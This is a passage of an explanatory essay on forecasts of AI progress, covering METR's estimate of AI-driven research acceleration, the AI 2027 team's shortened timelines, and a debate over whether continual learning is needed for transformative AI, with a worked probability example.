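METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, AI's contribution alone would raise the pace from 1 to about 1.7 ($1+0.8\times0.9=1.72$). The public version leaves out the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in computing power can't explain the change. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before.

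The AI 2027 team sharply shortened its timelines in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with that system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, largely because of METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

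A system could pass either milestone even if its weights stay fixed between releases. Kokotajlo expects automated research to come first and then produce continual learning. Patel finds it very implausible that AI systems without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build one that has it. Kokotajlo answers that they need only speed up the work researchers already do. In his example, a fivefold acceleration shrinks 5 to 15 years of remaining research to one to three years. At 1.7 times the normal pace, the same research would take about three to nine years, so his example requires the acceleration to grow much further.

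It also requires researchers to be exploring roughly the right kinds of methods. In the September 2026 discussion that Patel hosted, Charlie O'Neill said a lot depends on how far today's combination of transformers and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, automated researchers might keep refining the current method without finding one that learns on the job.

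Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that the forecasts overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of task its AI could complete with 80% success. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's earlier measurements predicted. METR and Naam could both be right, because METR's index consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable results, which suit simulated training, while Naam is writing about messier work. Patel's view would predict a gap between the two kinds of work, although poor judgment or unreliable tools could also cause it. The two findings also describe different companies, since Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

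How much the arrival of live learning should change a forecast depends on whether transformative AI needs it. The probability of transformative AI by some date can be written as

$$P(T)=P(L)\,P(T\mid L)+\left[1-P(L)\right]P(T\mid \text{not }L)$$

where $T$ is transformative AI and $L$ is effective learning on the job, both by that date. Suppose someone who agrees with Patel thinks $T$ is 60% likely with $L$ and 10% likely without it. If she gives $L$ a 40% chance, her forecast for $T$ is 30%. A convincing demonstration that raised $L$ to 70% would increase it to 45%. Someone who thinks $T$ is 50% likely with or without $L$ would not change his forecast at all.

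*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is close to the first position, arguing that methods for storing lessons in the weights may be nearer than most people assume, and that the path to general AI could be short if those methods scale and no other major obstacle appears. Nathan Lambert is closer to the second, since he expects scaling to produce the same abilities without a special method. In December, Patel forecast that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would not have automated all knowledge work. He expected AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge jobs to arrive within a decade or two.
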